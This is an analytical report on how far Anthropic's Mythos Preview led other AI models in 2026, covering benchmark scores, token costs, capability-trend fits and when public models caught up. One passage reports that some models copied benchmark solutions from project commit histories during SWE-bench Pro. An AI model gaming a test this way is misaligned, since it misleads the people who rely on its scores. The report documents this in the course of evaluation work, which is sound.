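Mythos Preview did beat Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp with about a fifth of the tokens, but that is only one test against an older model. On work where accuracy depends on long reasoning, cutting tokens that much could remove much of Mythos Preview's lead or hardly any of it. Anthropic has not published enough low-effort scores to tell.

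Equal spending could also mean giving the cheaper model more attempts. If each attempt used the same number of tokens, one attempt with Mythos Preview would cost as much as five with Opus 4.7. To match Mythos Preview's 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.7 would have to use its extra attempts to solve about 38% of the problems it failed on its first.

Attempts at the same problem are not independent. If they were, five attempts at a 64% success rate would almost never all fail. On tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its success rate would be 50% with one attempt and about 66% with five, so the extra attempts would turn only 31% of the failures into successes. If the same share held for Opus 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, its score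 would rise to about 75%, slightly below Mythos Preview's.

Those extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one worked. The benchmark uses hidden tests to do this. A programmer might have to review five patches to find the good one, and that time could cost more than the money saved on tokens. Repeated attempts with a cheaper model make more sense for many security flaws, which are easy to check by seeing whether an input crashes the program. Anthropic's partners had less reason to compare these costs while their usage was free.

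## How long did Mythos Preview's lead last?

Publicly available models caught up with Mythos Preview within 16 days on some tests and within about three months on most of the others. GPT-5.5 matched it on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in April, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed it on SWE-bench Pro in June. OpenAI's July model still trailed Mythos Preview by 13 points on that test. On Anthropic's index of overall ability, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the company's earlier trend.

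### How unusual was the jump?

Anthropic measures its progress with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indexes put models and benchmarks on one scale. For the AECI, Anthropic used data on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

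To look for a change of pace, Anthropic plots these scores against release dates. It keeps only the models that set a new record, each at its best setting. It then chooses one of them as a breakpoint, fits one line to the models before it and another to those after, and calculates

slope ratio = (points per year after the breakpoint) / (points per year before it)

With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3.

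The range is wide because so few models come after either breakpoint. With the later breakpoint, the second line depends on only Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced 61 days apart. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later, the same gain would have produced a slope about a third lower.

The distance above the old trend depends less on that choice. The Opus 4.7 system card puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend line that rises 13.6 points a year, which is about five months of progress. Opus 4.7 was one point above the line, within the margin of error. Epoch AI's estimated range for cybersecurity also includes five months.

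Mythos Preview's score is also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy to measure it precisely. Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. For the highest-scoring version of Mythos Preview, 95% of the results fell between 156.2 and 162.8. That 6.6-point range equals nearly half a year of progress at the old pace.

Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the index's greatest source of uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could raise or lower the score. It used the tests it regularly tracks, and if its researchers also use them to guide development, the index could overstate progress on other work.

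### Why Anthropic credited human research

The cause of the jump matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of AI progress into one. A steeper line could indicate that Claude models had begun to speed up their own development, but Anthropic concluded that this was not the cause.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people who made the advances, who said that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic concedes that this is the evidence it can least substantiate publicly, because the research is confidential, but it gave outside reviewers more detail.

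The timing only partly supports the conclusion. Mythos Preview could not have caused the gains that went into building it, but earlier models might have contributed to them.

Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff, who estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company argues that overall progress speeds up much less, because testing new ideas still takes a lot of computing power. By its estimate, doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. In the first weeks of internal use, employees also credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real, but smaller than they had thought or different in kind.

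Later models help show whether progress had sped up or had jumped only once. In June, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 an AECI score of 161.3, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. That is a gain of 2.4 points in 63 days, close to the 2.3 points that the old trend would have produced. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and also found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance.

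Anthropic interprets this as a single step up, after which progress continued at the old pace. The data fit that interpretation but don't rule out a moderate speed-up. At 28.8 points a year, scores would have risen 5.0 points in 63 days, and the 95% range for Mythos 5 extends about four points either side of its score. The steeper estimate of 67.4 points a year looks much too high, since it would have added nearly 12 points. In July, Anthropic scored Claude Opus 5 at 162.1, too close to Mythos 5's score to show any further acceleration.

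### When public models caught up

The table shows the number of days from 7 April to the release of the first publicly sold model that caught up with Mythos Preview. A model caught up if it scored higher, or if it scored lower by a margin so small that it could be due to chance.

| Test | Mythos Preview (%) | First public model to catch up | Its score (%) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 79.6 | Opus 4.7 | 78.0 | 9 |
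| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 82.0 | GPT-5.5 | 82.7 | 16 |
| CyberGym | 83.1 | GPT-5.5 | 81.8 | 16 |
| BrowseComp | 86.9 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1 | 16 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8 | Fable 5 | 80.0 | 63 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 56.8 | Fable 5 | 56.5 | 63 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7 | Fable 5 | 63.9 | 63 |
| ExploitBench | 74.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.5 | 93 |
| ExploitGym | 17.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 93 |
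| SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI models only | 77.8 | None by 9 July (GPT-5.6 Sol was closest) | 64.6 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro, Google models only | 77.8 | None in the July launch tables (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 54.2 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro, open-weight models only | 77.8 | None in the July launch tables | – | – |

Anthropic's later rescoring of OSWorld-Verified widened Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.7 to 2.6 points, which could still be chance.

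Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, did not close the larger gaps. It scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, 8.6 points below Mythos Preview, and 49.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, 7.0 points below. Twelve days later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but has safeguards that pass risky requests to Opus 4.8. According to a CodingFleet review, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two fifths of Mythos Preview's price.

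No public model in the launch tables from May to July beat Mythos Preview's 56.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Fable 5 fell short by 0.3 points and Opus 5 by 0.5, or about eight and 13 questions. Fable 5's safeguards may explain its shortfall, since Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without those safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a review from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 53% in Artificial Analysis's run of the exam and refused 9% of the questions. If those refusals counted as wrong answers, Fable 5 got about 58% of the remaining questions right.

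### How far behind was OpenAI?

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, and coding tests differ on whether OpenAI was still behind after three months. The model's 64.6% on SWE-bench Pro, taken alone, would suggest that it was far behind. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Fable 5 by 72.7% to 69.7% on DeepSWE, which uses newly written problems, but Fable 5 led by 53.5% to 47.5% on FrontierCode, which also grades code quality.

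GPT-5.6 Sol may suit some kinds of coding better than others, but there are also reasons to distrust SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. This differs from memorization because the model finds the answer during the test. The programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI published its own criticism of the benchmark the day before it released GPT-5.6, and suggested that the model's low score may explain the timing. OpenAI did have a motive to criticize the benchmark, but Artificial Analysis had already dropped it for its own reasons.

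Fable 5's scores also suggest how Mythos Preview would have ranked on a general index, which was unknown because access to Mythos Preview was restricted. The two models scored about the same on the exam and on OSWorld-Verified, and Fable 5 was slightly ahead on SWE-bench Pro. On version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis's index, Fable 5 scored 59.9, GPT-5.6 Sol 58.9, Opus 4.8 55.7 and GPT-5.5 54.8. Mythos Preview would therefore probably have ranked above GPT-5.5 in April, and OpenAI had nearly closed that gap by July. This evidence is indirect, because Fable 5 was newer and may have been better at tasks that the shared tests don't cover.

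OpenAI also caught up in building exploits, the ability that had most worried Anthropic. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol was within a point of Mythos Preview. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 24.9% of tasks within two hours, compared with 17.5% for Mythos Preview. Part of that lead may come from test conditions, because OpenAI used a faster connection than its customers get. But GPT-5.5 scored only 1.7 points higher in OpenAI's tests than in the original study, so the conditions probably don't explain the whole 7.4-point gap. OpenAI took about three months to catch up, compared with the six to 18 that Anthropic had expected.

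Most customers still could not use these abilities in full. OpenAI ran its cyber tests with reduced safeguards and offered wider access only to verified defenders. Fable 5 passed cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. On 24 July, 108 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic began letting all customers use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws. It still blocked riskier work, such as searching for flaws in programs whose source code is not available.

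### Why Mythos 5 gained so little

Mythos 5, the restricted successor, scored only slightly higher than Mythos Preview on three of the main April tests. The table compares those gains with its gains on four other tests. The last column shows each gain as a share of what Mythos Preview got wrong. The CyberGym score for Mythos 5 comes from CodingFleet's review, and the other scores come from Anthropic.

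| Test | Mythos Preview (%) | Mythos 5 (%) | Gain (points) | Share of failures removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8 | 80.3 | 2.5 | 11 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 56.8 | 59.0 | 2.2 | 5 |
| CyberGym | 83.1 | 83.8 | 0.7 | 4 |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first search, 256,000 tokens | 85.7 | 91.1 | 5.4 | 38 |
| ArxivMath | 68.7 | 78.5 | 9.8 | 31 |
| RiemannBench | 43.0 | 55.0 | 12.0 | 21 |
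| BioMysteryBench, hard questions | 29.6 | 46.1 | 16.5 | 23 |

None of the first three gains reaches two standard errors under the cautious formula for separate tests. The larger gains on the two mathematics tests are also uncertain, because ArxivMath has 71 problems and RiemannBench has only 25.

Saturation likely explains the small gains on CyberGym and SWE-bench Pro. Many of the remaining failures are probably on faulty or vague tasks, where a more capable model would do little better. Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Opus 5 scored 80.3%, 80.0% and 79.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a spread of about eight problems. OpenAI estimates that 30% of the benchmark is broken, which makes a practical limit near 80% plausible.

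Saturation is a weaker explanation for the small gain on Humanity's Last Exam, since later models scored much higher. Mythos 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview and may just not have been much better. With tools, it scored 64.5%, slightly below Mythos Preview's 64.7%, but Anthropic tested it with a limit of 1 million tokens per question instead of 3 million, and without context compaction.

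Anthropic's June results also include two tests on which Mythos Preview had already fallen behind a public model. On ArxivMath, which draws its problems from recent research papers, GPT-5.5 scored 71.5% and Opus 4.8 scored 71.8%. Both were ahead of Mythos Preview by about two problems, which could be chance. On the hard questions in BioMysteryBench, a biology test, Opus 4.8 scored 10 points higher than Mythos Preview.

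### The position at the end of 2026

By November, Anthropic was selling a model to the public that clearly beat Mythos Preview on Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists these scores with tools, to which the table adds Mythos Preview's score from April:

| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 74.2 |
| Opus 5.5 | 67.7 |
| Fable 5.1 | 65.6 |
| Mythos Preview (April) | 64.7 |
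| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2 |

Fable 5.2 outscored Mythos Preview by 9.5 points, or about 240 questions, which is far too many to be chance. Anthropic's November table doesn't include scores without tools. If tools helped Fable 5.2 as much as they helped Mythos Preview, it would score about 66% without them, well above Mythos Preview's 56.8%.

GPT-6 Astra scored the same as GPT-5.5 Pro did in April, 7.5 points below Mythos Preview. OpenAI left the exam out of its GPT-5.6 announcement in July, so the company may have stopped prioritizing it. Differences in search tools could also explain part of the gap.

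Mythos Preview also cost more than three times as much as Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organizations for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

Humanity's Last Exam is the only one of the five main April benchmarks in Anthropic's November table. Anthropic had dropped CyberGym by July because it considered the test saturated, and it now reports CyScenarioBench and a test of whether models can rediscover known flaws. FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2 have replaced SWE-bench Pro, and OSWorld 2.1 has replaced OSWorld-Verified. Terminal-Bench appears only in a version for scientific research. OpenAI still reported SWE-bench Pro and BrowseComp in its July announcement, but it had moved to newer versions of Terminal-Bench and OSWorld and gave no CyberGym score.
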